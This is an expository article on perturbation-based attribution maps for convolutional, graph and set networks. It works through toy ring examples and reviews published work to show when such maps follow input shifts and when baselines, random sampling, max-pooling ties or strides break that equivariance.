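# Perturbation-based explanations of neural networks with weight sharing and built-in invariances

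## How weight sharing, invariance and perturbation maps work

Perturbation-based methods explain a neural network's output by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. For example, someone covers part of a photograph, or blanks out a moment of a heart recording, and runs the network again. If the score for "dog" drops sharply when the dog's face is covered, the face mattered to that score. Repeating this at every location gives one number per location, and these numbers are usually drawn over the input as a heat map, called an attribution map or saliency map. *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) traces the approach back to 2013. It attributes part of the approach's appeal to the fact that it works on almost any model, since it needs only inputs and outputs.

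Many of the networks that people explain with perturbation maps apply the same small computation at every location of the input and then merge the results, so the output depends on whether a pattern is present and hardly at all on where it is. It is not obvious that a map of important locations can faithfully describe a computation that largely ignores location. To see when it can, we need the details of both the map and the network.

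### One filter, applied everywhere

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a fully connected layer, the simplest design, every unit has a separate weight for every input value. A convolutional layer instead has a small block of weights, the filter, which covers a patch of perhaps 3 by 3 pixels. At each location, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and writes the result into a new grid, the feature map. Using the same nine weights for every patch is called weight sharing. A 3-by-3 filter over a single colour channel has nine weights regardless of image size, whereas a fully connected layer over a 16-by-16 image needs 256 for each output unit (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

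A simple nonlinear step normally follows. The usual one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For a one-dimensional signal $x$, a filter with weights $w_l$ and a bias $b$, the feature map at position $p$ is then

$$h_p(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_l w_l\, x_{p+l} + b\Big).$$

Shifting the signal by $k$ places gives a new signal $x'$ with $x'_p = x_{p-k}$. Putting this into the formula gives $h_p(x') = h_{p-k}(x)$, so the feature map shifts by the same $k$ places. This property is called equivariance, which means that the output transforms in the same way as the input. It holds for any weight values, as long as the weights are the same at every $p$. *Rotation equivariant vector field networks* (2016) explains in words that every pixel neighbourhood of the original image reappears a few pixels over in the shifted image, so an operation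 on fixed neighbourhoods must give the same answers a few pixels over.

The converse also holds. Requiring a local linear operation to commute with every shift forces it to share weights, which makes it a convolution. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Jespersen, 2026) derives the convolutional network from that one requirement, following the general scheme of *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021).

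A classifier has to output a score, but a feature map is a grid. Global pooling reduces the grid to one value by taking the maximum, sum or mean of the responses at all locations. The shifted feature map holds the same numbers as the original in different places, and none of these operations depends on their order, so the pooled output stays exactly the same. This is invariance, and the transformations that leave the output unchanged, here the shifts, make up the model's symmetry group. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) illustrates the difference between invariance and equivariance with a picture of a cat. If the cat moves one pixel to the right, the probability that the picture contains a cat should not change (invariance), while a mask that outlines the cat should move one pixel to the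 right (equivariance).

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) compares a convolutional network with one that does not share weights. The input is a ring of $P$ positions. The convolutional network applies the same filter at each position, passes the results through a nonlinear function and sums them. The other network uses the same patches but a separate filter at each position, so it has $P$ times as many weights. It is in general shift-invariant only if all its filters are identical, so it must learn this invariance from data, whereas the convolutional network has it by construction. When the positions are statistically independent, the convolutional network learns exactly $P$ times faster. Correlation between positions, which is common in natural images, can reduce this advantage.

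Weight sharing and pooling can also produce invariance for data with no grid. A graph network, such as one for molecules, uses one shared rule to update every node from its neighbours and then pools over all nodes, so the numbering of the nodes makes no difference. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) introduced a kind of set network that passes each element, such as a point in a point cloud, through one shared network and adds up the results, so the order of the elements doesn't matter.

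### A toy model on a ring

A model small enough to work out by hand shows most of what matters. Take twelve positions in a circle, numbered 1 to 12 like the hours on a clock face, so that 12 and 1 are neighbours. Each position holds a 0 or a 1. There is a single filter with weights (1, 1, 1) and bias −2, followed by a ReLU:

$$h_p(x) = \max(0,\ x_{p-1} + x_p + x_{p+1} - 2).$$

Three neighbouring ones give 3 − 2 = 1, two give 0, and one or none gives a negative number, which the ReLU turns into 0. The filter therefore responds only to three ones in a row. Global pooling over the twelve responses produces the output $f(x)$.

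| Signal | Ones at | Feature map | Output, max pooling | Output, sum pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | 1 at position 4, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 and 9, 10, 11 | 1 at positions 4 and 10, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 2 |

With max pooling, the output depends only on whether the pattern occurs, so A and B give the same output. Sum pooling counts the windows that contain the pattern, and mean pooling divides that count by twelve. If signal A moves two places round the ring, its ones are at positions 5, 6 and 7, the feature map has its 1 at position 6, and the output of max or sum pooling is still 1. The invariance is exact for all twelve shifts because a ring has no edge where part of the pattern could be lost.

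Without the ReLU, the model could not distinguish signal A from any other signal with three ones. A lemma in *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) shows that a convolution feeding straight into global average pooling, with no nonlinear step between, amounts to averaging the input, multiplying by the sum of the filter's weights and adding the bias. On the ring, with a sum in place of the average, the output would be three times the number of ones, minus 24. Signal A would score −15, and so would ones at 1, 5 and 9. With the ReLU, signal A scores 1 and the scattered signal scores 0. Pattern detection therefore depends on the nonlinear step, which also makes the effect of removing a location depend on its neighbours.

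### Removing one location at a time

The simplest perturbation map replaces one location by a baseline, a value that stands in for "nothing here", and leaves the rest of the input alone. Write $x^{(i \to b)}$ for the input $x$ with the baseline $b$ at location $i$. The single-location effect is

$$e_i(x) = f(x) - f\big(x^{(i \to b)}\big),$$

and the map is the list of these effects over all locations. A positive effect means that the original value at $i$ raised the output relative to the baseline, a negative one that it lowered it.

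For signal A with a baseline of 0, setting position 3 to 0 leaves ones only at positions 4 and 5. No window then contains three ones, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and $e_3 = 1$. The same happens at positions 4 and 5. The other nine positions already hold zeros, so setting them to 0 changes nothing. The map is therefore 1 at positions 3, 4 and 5 and 0 everywhere else, under both max and sum pooling. The effects add up to 3, although the original output was only 1, because removing any one of the three ones reduces the output by the full 1.

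The map depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the effects at positions 3, 4 and 5 are zero because those positions already hold a 1. Under sum pooling, positions 2 and 6 each have an effect of −1, because a fourth 1 next to the other three completes a second window. Under max pooling, the map is zero everywhere. All of these maps are correct, but a baseline of 0 shows which 1s the output depends on, while a baseline of 1 shows where another 1 would increase the output.

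Zero is a natural baseline for binary signals, but photographs have no equivalent, because a black or grey patch can itself be part of the picture. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, list the substitutes in use: zeros, a default such as grey, a blurred copy of the image, samples from a generative model, or an average over values drawn from data. They note that large smooth shapes, such as mountains, remain visible after blurring. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review the main families of attribution methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions of this kind. They want anyone who publishes a heat map to state the baseline and the type of perturbation, which seems a minimal requirement given what happened to signal A.

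Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the method to deep learning in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability that an eight-layer network gave to the correct class at each position. This removes a patch rather than a single location, but the subtraction is the same. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the network's top label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus took such results as evidence that the network located the object itself rather than relying only on its surroundings.

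### Gradients, masks and Shapley values

Covert and colleagues found that 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, differ in only three choices: how to remove parts of the input, which model behaviour to record, and how to summarize the results. Removing one location at a time is among the summaries that need the least computation. Related methods vary the size of the change or the number of locations changed together.

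The gradient is the limit of very small single-location perturbations. If we lower $x_i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ instead of replacing it, and divide the resulting drop in output by $\varepsilon$, the ratio approaches the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turned the gradient into a saliency map by taking the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the three colour channels for a colour image. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all pixels, whereas occlusion needs a separate run of the network for each position.

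A gradient can fail to explain a model's output for a particular image because it may not depend on the image. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) shows this with a linear classifier, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, whose gradient is $w$ for every image. The paper suggests multiplying the input by a mask and differentiating with respect to the mask, which gives $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. For a linear model, this is exactly the effect of setting $x_i$ to zero. For any other model, it extrapolates from a tiny change to complete removal, and the result can be badly wrong if the function curves between the current value of $x_i$ and zero.

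On signal A, the gradient happens to be correct. It is 1 at positions 3, 4 and 5 and 0 elsewhere, the same as the single-location map. This depends on counting the ReLU's slope as zero at its threshold, where it has no derivative, as Simonyan and colleagues and most software do. The windows centred on positions 3 and 5 sit exactly at that threshold.

Learned masks change many locations together. Fong and Vedaldi give every pixel a number $m$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it, and let an optimiser search for the mask that minimises

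$$\lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f\big(\Phi(x; m)\big).$$

Here $\Phi(x; m)$ is the image after masking with blur, noise or a constant colour. The first term penalizes every deleted pixel, the second is the score that the deletion should lower, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. They call this the deletion game. In the opposite version, the preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high. The two games can have quite different solutions. On signal A, deleting any one of the three ones brings the output to zero, so the deletion game has three equally good solutions of one position each, while the preservation game has to keep all three ones.

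An optimiser with this much freedom also finds masks that exploit quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask contained structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network no longer recognised the picture. They therefore penalised irregular masks and shifted the image slightly at random during the search. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi also objected to the exchange rate $\lambda$, since nobody can say how much score a pixel is worth. They fixed the area of the mask in advance, found the best smooth mask of that area, and reported the smallest area that brings the score up to a chosen level. The resulting mask has a clear meaning because no smaller allowed mask reaches that level. These masks already perturb whole regions instead of points.

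The last relative, the Shapley value, comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. The players here are the $n$ locations. For a set $S$ of locations, let $v(S)$ be the output when the locations in $S$ keep their values and all others take the baseline. The Shapley value of location $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big],$$

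where $N$ is the set of all locations. The bracket is what $i$ adds when it joins $S$. The weights look odd but do something simple: $1/n$ gives every possible size of $S$, from 0 to $n-1$, the same share, and the binomial coefficient divides that share equally among the sets of that size. The result equals the average contribution of $i$ when the locations arrive one by one, over every possible order of arrival.

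The Shapley values for signal A can be calculated by hand. The output jumps from 0 to 1 when the last of the three ones is added. Each one is last in a third of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the nine zeros have a value of 0. The values sum to 1, which is the difference between the output for signal A and the output for an all-baseline input. Shapley values always sum to this difference, but single-location effects generally do not, and for signal A they summed to 3.

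The single-location effect uses only one term of the formula's sum, the one in which $S$ contains every other location. Covert and colleagues observe that such a score neglects interactions between parts, including redundancy, where either of two parts would suffice without the other. However, it takes much less computation. In the toy model, a single-location map needs twelve altered inputs, while exact Shapley values need all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets. A photograph has far too many subsets to evaluate, so people who compute Shapley values for images approximate them, typically by sampling.

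### Three demands on a map

A map is faithful if it agrees with how the model computes its output, but people may mean any of three things by this.

Users may want the map to respect the model's symmetry. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that if a model finds the same abnormal heartbeat in an electrocardiogram before and after a shift in time, the highlighted stretch should shift with the signal. This does not always happen. In one of their examples, a network gave a picture of a T-shirt and a shifted copy exactly the same probability, yet a popular method, Gradient SHAP, produced visibly different maps for the two. Single-location removal meets the requirement if the shift leaves the baseline unchanged, as it does with an all-zero baseline. For example, shifting signal A two places round the ring moves the three effects to positions 5, 6 and 7. But the requirement is weak on its own, because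 a map that gives every location the same score also meets it without showing which locations matter.

Or they may want the map to show all the evidence that the model uses. Simonyan and colleagues warned early on that a saliency map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, so they used colour to extend the highlighted area when locating objects. Missing part of an object is less serious than missing evidence that the model uses, which can happen when a pattern occurs more than once and no single copy is necessary. Signal A has only one copy, so the single-location map misses none of the evidence.

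The third demand is that the map identify the pattern that the model detected, and even signal A's map fails to do this. Another shift-invariant model, $g(x) = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{12} - 2)$, counts the ones anywhere on the ring and subtracts two. On signal A it outputs 1, and removing any of the three ones brings the output to 0, so its single-location map is identical to the toy model's. But with ones at positions 1, 5 and 9, $g$ outputs 1 and the toy model outputs 0. The map for signal A therefore can't show whether the model requires three ones in a row or any three ones.

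Trained networks show a similar difference between what a feature responds to and what the output depends on. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest response in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. An occlusion map of the output would correctly highlight the wheel, but it would not show which property of the wheel the network used, and it would give little hint that this feature map responded to the text.

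## Do perturbation maps move when the input moves?

Respect for the model's symmetry is the easiest of the three demands on a map to check, because a few lines of algebra determine whether single-location perturbation meets it. Crabbé and van der Schaar published this algebra in 2023, along with a way to score methods that don't fully respect the symmetry and experiments on invariant networks for several kinds of data.

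### Two scores for symmetry

Let $g$ be a symmetry of the model, such as a shift by two places, and let $gx$ be the result of applying $g$ to the input $x$. The model's invariance means that $f(gx) = f(x)$. An explanation $e(x)$ is invariant if $e(gx) = e(x)$ and equivariant if $e(gx) = g\,e(x)$, where $g$ acts on the explanation as it does on the input.

Which property to want depends on the kind of explanation. For attribution maps it is equivariance, as with the shifted heartbeat. Other methods list the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or report whether the network's internal activations contain some human concept, such as "has a foot" for a piece of furniture. Moving the input gives neither answer a reason to change, so Crabbé and van der Schaar expect these explanations to be invariant. They measure both properties by averaging over the group $G$ of symmetries:

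$$\mathrm{Inv}_G(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big[e(gx),\,e(x)\big],\qquad \mathrm{Equiv}_G(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big[e(gx),\,g\,e(x)\big].$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of symmetries and $s$ measures how similar two explanations are. For maps, $s$ is the cosine similarity $a\cdot b/(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert)$, which is 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when no location has a nonzero score in both. It does not depend on the overall scale of a map, which they consider harmless because scaling doesn't change the ranking of the locations or the ratios between their scores.

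An equivariant map can give positions different scores even when the model ignores position. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes two symmetry requirements using the function $f(x,y)=x+y$, whose output stays the same when $x$ and $y$ trade places. "Weak symmetry" requires equal scores only when the swap leaves the input unchanged, as with (2, 2), while "strong symmetry" requires them for every input. Single-location removal with a baseline of 0 gives scores of 3 and 1 for the input (3, 1), and 1 and 3 for (1, 3). The scores move with the values, so the map is equivariant but violates strong symmetry. On the toy ring, strong symmetry would force every map to be flat, since some shift carries any position to any other.

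### The proof for single-location perturbation

The proposition has two conditions. First, each symmetry must only rearrange the values among locations, without mixing or rescaling them, so $(gx)_i = x_{\pi(i)}$, where $\pi$ is a reordering of the locations. A shift by $k$ places, for example, has $\pi(i)=i-k$. Second, each symmetry must leave the baseline unchanged, so $b_{\pi(i)}=b_i$ for every location $i$, where $b_i$ is the baseline's value at that location.

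Write $r_i(x)$ for the input $x$ with $b_i$ put in at location $i$, so that $e_i(x)=f(x)-f(r_i(x))$. The proof compares two ways of making the same altered input: shifting first and then replacing location $i$, or replacing location $\pi(i)$ first and then shifting. At every location $j$ other than $i$, both results hold $x_{\pi(j)}$. At $i$, the first holds $b_i$ and the second holds $b_{\pi(i)}$, and these are equal by the second condition. Hence $r_i(gx)=g\,r_{\pi(i)}(x)$, and

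$$e_i(gx)=f(gx)-f\big(g\,r_{\pi(i)}(x)\big)=f(x)-f\big(r_{\pi(i)}(x)\big)=e_{\pi(i)}(x).$$

The middle step uses the model's invariance twice. The last expression is the original map rearranged in the same way as the input, as equivariance requires.

Signal A has ones at positions 3, 4 and 5. Shifting it by two places around the ring moves the ones to 5, 6 and 7. Setting position 3 of the original signal to 0 leaves ones at 4 and 5. Setting position 5 of the shifted signal to 0 leaves ones at 6 and 7, which is the same result shifted by two places. The model therefore gives the same output in both cases, and the effect at position 5 after the shift equals the effect at position 3 before it.

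The argument also holds for baselines other than zero. With a baseline of 1 and sum pooling, signal A has effects of −1 at positions 2 and 6, which move to 4 and 8 after the shift. If the model is invariant under all shifts, the baseline must have the same value at every position. For a colour photograph, it can be any uniform colour, because a shift does not exchange the colour channels. If the model is invariant only under a smaller group, such as quarter turns and reflections, the baseline must be constant only within each orbit, so it could darken evenly towards all four corners.

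Crabbé and van der Schaar state the result for a fixed baseline, but their proof uses the baseline in only one step, which also holds if the baseline is computed from the input and moves with it. A blurred copy of the input meets this condition as long as the blur wraps around the edges as the shift does.

### Baselines that depend on position or chance

The result can fail if even one baseline value differs from the rest. Suppose the baseline is 1 at position 4 and 0 everywhere else on the ring. With max pooling, the map for signal A is 1 at positions 3 and 5 but 0 at position 4, because replacing the 1 there with the baseline value of 1 leaves the input unchanged. When the pattern doesn't cover position 4, all three of its positions score 1.

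| Shift of signal A | Ones at | Map is 1 at | Equivariance requires 1 at | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 4, 6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 7 | 0.82 |
| 11 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 0.5 |

The eight remaining shifts, from 3 to 10, also have a similarity of 0.82. Averaging over all twelve shifts gives an Equiv score of 0.78. Starting instead from the copy with ones at 5, 6 and 7 gives 0.95, with the same model, method and group. The score for one input therefore depends on the position of its pattern, which is a good reason to average over many inputs.

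Random baselines fail differently, because the map can change even when the input does not. If a new coin toss sets the baseline to 0 or 1 for each position in each run, then on signal A with max pooling, each of the three ones has an effect of 1 when its coin gives 0 and no effect otherwise. Two runs on the same unshifted signal therefore produce the same map only one time in eight. The average over many runs is 1/2 at each of the three positions, and this average moves with the signal. The same holds in general if the draws follow the same distribution at every location. If the substitutes come from the same place in other photographs, the distribution usually differs between the centre and the edge, and even the average map will not follow a shift. A low Equiv score can result from either sampling noise or this lasting asymmetry. Running the method twice on the untransformed input would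 help separate them, since any disagreement there is noise.

### Gradients and ties in max pooling

Gradients have a similar guarantee, with a weaker condition on the symmetry and an extra condition on the model. If $f$ is invariant and differentiable, and $M$ is the matrix that carries out $g$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla f(gx)=(M^{-1})^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla f(x).$$

For rotations, reflections and rearrangements, $(M^{-1})^{\mathsf T}$ equals $M$, so the gradient transforms exactly as the input does. The plain gradient uses no baseline, which could otherwise break this match.

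Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, does have one. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input and multiplies the result, location by location, by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x)=(x-b)\odot\int_0^1\nabla f\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\,dt.$$

For signal A with an all-zero baseline, the gradient at each of the three ones is 1 only when $3t$ exceeds 2, in the last third of the path, so each gets a score of 1/3, the same as its Shapley value. If the symmetry leaves $b$ unchanged, the path to the shifted input is the shifted path, and the gradients along it are the shifted gradients. The multiplication then preserves equivariance if the symmetry only rearranges locations, but not for every rotation. For example, the function $x^2+y^2$ is invariant under rotation about the origin. At the point (1, 0), the gradient times the input is (2, 0). After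 a 30-degree rotation, it is (1.5, 0.5), while equivariance requires (1.73, 1). This matters for point clouds, since rotating an object mixes the coordinates of each point.

Max pooling breaks the differentiability condition whenever two locations tie for the maximum, because the derivative does not exist there. Signal B has the pattern at positions 3 to 5 and again at 9 to 11, so its feature map ties with a value of 1 at positions 4 and 10. Software needs a rule for assigning the gradient in this case. If it always picks the tied location with the lowest index, the gradient map is 1 at positions 3, 4 and 5 and 0 at 9, 10 and 11. A shift by six places leaves signal B unchanged, so an equivariant map would have to score both copies equally. Under the lowest-index rule, the map moves with the signal for six of the twelve shifts and highlights the other copy for the remaining six, which gives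 an Equiv score of 0.5. Splitting the gradient evenly between tied locations gives 1/2 at all six positions and raises the score to 1.

Software follows both rules. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) reports that the libraries' max pooling uses the first tied entry, and compares this with averaging over all tied entries. Microsoft documents the lowest-index rule for max pooling in its DirectML library. According to PyTorch's documentation, `torch.amax` and `max` over a whole array divide the gradient evenly between equal maxima, but `max` over a single axis sends it all to one entry. TensorFlow (2015) also divides the gradient in the code for its general maximum operation. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, a user applied two-dimensional max pooling to four equal values and found the whole gradient on one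 corner. A respondent agreed that this departs from the even split that the library generally prefers, but saw little interest in changing it. Implementing the same global max pooling with different functions can therefore give identical predictions but different gradient maps.

How often this happens depends on the data. Boustany notes that areas of identical pixels are common in images, particularly on flat surfaces and around the edges of objects. ReLU also has a point without a derivative, but software uses the same slope there at every location, so this doesn't break equivariance. Single-location perturbation avoids the problem because it uses only outputs, and the maximum of two equal numbers is well defined.

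### Tests on exactly invariant networks

Crabbé and van der Schaar measured these properties on five networks that are invariant by construction. They used padding that wraps around the edges to make the convolutional networks exactly shift-invariant, and added a border of ten black pixels to the clothing images so that a shift would not cut anything off.

| Data | Symmetries | Network and pooling | Test inputs |
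|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats (ECG), 187 time steps | 187 cyclic shifts | Convolutional, mean | 1,000 |
| Molecules (Mutagenicity) | Reordering the atoms | Graph network, sum | 433 |
| 3D objects (ModelNet40), 1,000 points each | Reordering the points | Deep Sets, maximum | 1,000 |
| Film reviews (IMDb), up to 128 tokens | Reordering the tokens | Bag of words, sum | 500 |
| Clothing images (FashionMNIST) | 100 shifts | Convolutional, mean | 500 |

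They also tested two image networks, for CIFAR-100 and STL-10, that are only approximately invariant and raise separate problems.

They sampled 50 reorderings for the molecules and the point clouds, because a thousand points have far too many orders to try. With 1,000 test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the average score is off by more than 0.02 below one in ten thousand. For the 433 molecules, it only puts that chance below about 3%, although the paper's plots suggest those averages had settled too. The paper reports exact averages for the other datasets, but that can't be literally true for the film reviews, because 128 tokens also have too many orders to try.

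Six of the methods they tried produce attribution maps. Feature Ablation perturbs one location at a time, and Occlusion perturbs a patch. Integrated Gradients and DeepLift compare the input with a baseline, here all zeros. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at randomly chosen points, and Feature Permutation replaces a value with one from another input. Some combinations were impossible. For example, Feature Permutation does not work on molecules with different numbers of atoms.

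Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation consistently failed to be equivariant, which Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute to the methods' random baselines. In five clothing images they picked to illustrate the problem, the Gradient SHAP map of the shifted image had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.21 with the map that equivariance requires. As with the T-shirt, the predictions hardly changed, but a reader who saw only the maps might well conclude that the reasons for the predictions had changed.

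Where the theorem applies, a score of 1 mainly confirms that the code is correct. Feature Ablation with an all-zero baseline had to score 1 on these networks, apart from rounding error. The gradient methods were slightly more likely to score below 1 because of ties in max pooling, but only the network for 3D objects uses max pooling, so the experiments hardly test this. The paper's practical advice is to use a baseline that the symmetry leaves unchanged and a method that preserves the symmetry.

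The results for the other kinds of explanation also matched the theory. Methods that trace influential training examples through the model's loss were invariant. Methods that use the network's internal activations were invariant only when applied to a layer after pooling. Before pooling, the activations still move with the input, which can cause errors in a concept detector.

### Averaging over shifts

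A method that fails can be repaired at some cost. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose averaging its explanations over all transformed copies of the input:

$$e_{\mathrm{inv}}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}e(gx).$$

Transforming $x$ first only reorders the copies in the sum, so $e_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is invariant. In tests on concept detectors for the heartbeats and the clothing images, the Inv score rose steadily with the number of transformed copies and reached 1 when the average covered the whole group.

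This is the wrong formula for an attribution map. With an all-zero baseline, averaging the maps of the twelve shifted copies of signal A gives every position a score of 3/12 = 0.25. The flat map is perfectly invariant and contains no information about location. Each map has to move back to the original position before it enters the average:

$$e_{\mathrm{eq}}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}e(gx).$$

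If we replace $x$ by $hx$ for any symmetry $h$ and write $g'=gh$, then $g^{-1}=h\,g'^{-1}$ and the sum becomes $h\,e_{\mathrm{eq}}(x)$, so $e_{\mathrm{eq}}$ is equivariant. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) gives the general principle behind the formula, which is that a function is equivariant exactly when transforming its input and then undoing the transformation on its output always gives the original result.

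For the faulty baseline with a 1 at position 4, shifting back before averaging gives 11/12 at each of positions 3, 4 and 5 under max pooling, because each position is replaced with the baseline's 1 in only one of the twelve shifts. Keeping signal A fixed and averaging over twelve baselines, each with its 1 at a different position, gives the same map. So for single-location perturbation, the repair replaces the chosen baseline with a mixture of its shifted copies. It also takes 144 altered inputs instead of 12, whereas a constant baseline is equivariant without averaging. Crabbé and van der Schaar likewise prefer methods with built-in symmetry and reserve averaging for cases where no such method is available.

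*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses the version that shifts back for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches before processing it. The method is designed to remove the grid-like marks that the patches leave in attribution maps. It applies small random shifts and rotations to the image, computes how the network weights each pixel, undoes the transformation on each map and averages the results. The patch grid stays in place while the picture moves, so after the undoing step the grid marks land in different places and partly cancel, while the marks that belong to the picture line up. Because the method uses only small transformations rather than a whole group, the map is equivariant only approximately and only for small movements.

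Averaging changes the explanation but not the model. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) instead changes the model, using the equivariance of attribution maps as a training signal so that the model learns to use corresponding evidence before and after a transformation. This makes sense for a model whose evidence changes when the image moves, but for the exactly invariant networks above, an inconsistent map can only come from the explanation method.

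### Adding a constant to every input

The idea of testing explanations with a change that the model ignores predates the work on symmetry groups. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant vector $m$ to every input and compensated for it in the network. If a first-layer unit computes $w\cdot x+b_1$, then changing its bias to $b_2=b_1-w\cdot m$ gives

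$$w\cdot(x+m)+b_2=w\cdot x+b_1.$$

All later activations are therefore the same. The two networks have the same weights and, for corresponding inputs, the same outputs and gradients. They differ only in the numbers that represent an image.

The test network had three fully connected layers and classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1 in the first version and from −1 to 0 in the second. Plain gradients gave identical maps for both. Gradient times input gave different maps because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values. Integrated Gradients gave different maps with a baseline of zeros, but identical maps when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, because that value shifted with the images.

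The same thing happens to single-location perturbation. Subtracting 1 from every value on the toy ring turns zeros into −1 and ones into 0, and the bias must change from −2 to 1 to compensate. A baseline of 0 now corresponds to an original value of 1. Signal A's map under max pooling, which was 1 at positions 3, 4 and 5, becomes zero everywhere. Subtracting 1 from the baseline as well restores the original map. For the digits, which are white on black, covering a pixel with 0 paints it black in the original version and white in the shifted one.

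A single fixed value does not work for every shift of this kind. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image instead of a uniform constant, a uniformly dark baseline no longer matched the data, and Integrated Gradients failed with that baseline too. They then made a shift from a drawing of a cat, limited to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. Several methods produced explanations of the digit in which the cat was visible. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, which does not change when the same shift is added to every image.

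"Unreliable" seems a little harsh for the uniform shift, where the maps differ because 0 stands for two different colours. Describing the baseline as black or white, rather than as 0, removes the ambiguity. The cat is more troubling. It obviously does not belong in an explanation of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that the equivalent error in audio or text might go unnoticed.

### A perfect score for a useless map

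Equivariance does not rule out a flat map, even one that is zero everywhere. The cosine score is undefined for an all-zero map, because the formula divides zero by zero. This matters in practice because repeated patterns can make a correctly computed single-location map zero everywhere.

A map can also score 1 while highlighting the wrong positions. Suppose a method gives each position on the ring the value found six places further on, $e_i(x)=x_{i+6}$. For signal A, it highlights positions 9, 10 and 11, directly opposite the pattern. When the signal moves, the highlighted positions move with it, so the Equiv score is exactly 1, although the method never runs the model. Crabbé and van der Schaar offer their scores as one of several checks that an explanation should pass.

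The proposition refutes the broad objection to perturbation maps that changing locations one at a time can never suit a model that ignores position. With a suitable baseline, the map follows every shift exactly. But whether the map includes all the evidence and identifies the pattern the model detected depends on how the output changes when a single location changes, which the map's symmetry does not determine.

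## Networks that are only approximately invariant

The proof that single-location maps follow every shift assumes a model whose output never changes under a shift. Crabbé and van der Schaar had to build their convolutional networks with wrap-around padding and global pooling to meet this condition. Most networks in everyday use do not meet it.

### Strides and subsampling

The toy model applies its filter at all twelve positions of the ring, but many convolutional networks skip positions to save computation. The step from one window to the next is called the stride. With a stride of 2, the toy model's windows would start only at odd positions, covering 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and so on. If the input has ones at positions 3, 4 and 5, the second window contains all three and the output is 1. Shifting the ones by one place, to 4, 5 and 6, changes the output to 0 because no window contains all three. The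 model is still invariant under shifts by an even number of places, so its symmetry group has six shifts instead of twelve.

With a baseline of 0, the single-location map is 1 at positions 3, 4 and 5 for the first run and zero everywhere for the second. Both maps are correct, since removing a 1 can't lower an output that is already 0. The map doesn't follow the shift because the model's output differs between the two runs.

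In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) give almost the same example, a detector that responds only when a part is centred on an even pixel. Strides multiply from layer to layer, and in InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, their product is 60 in each direction, so exact invariance can be expected for only one shift in 3,600. Azulay and Weiss also shifted 1,000 photographs by one pixel and ran six pretrained networks on them. The top label changed in up to about 30% of cases. The rate depended on how they made the shift. For one version of ResNet50, it was 14% when they moved the crop window and 29% when they moved a small copy of the picture across a black background.

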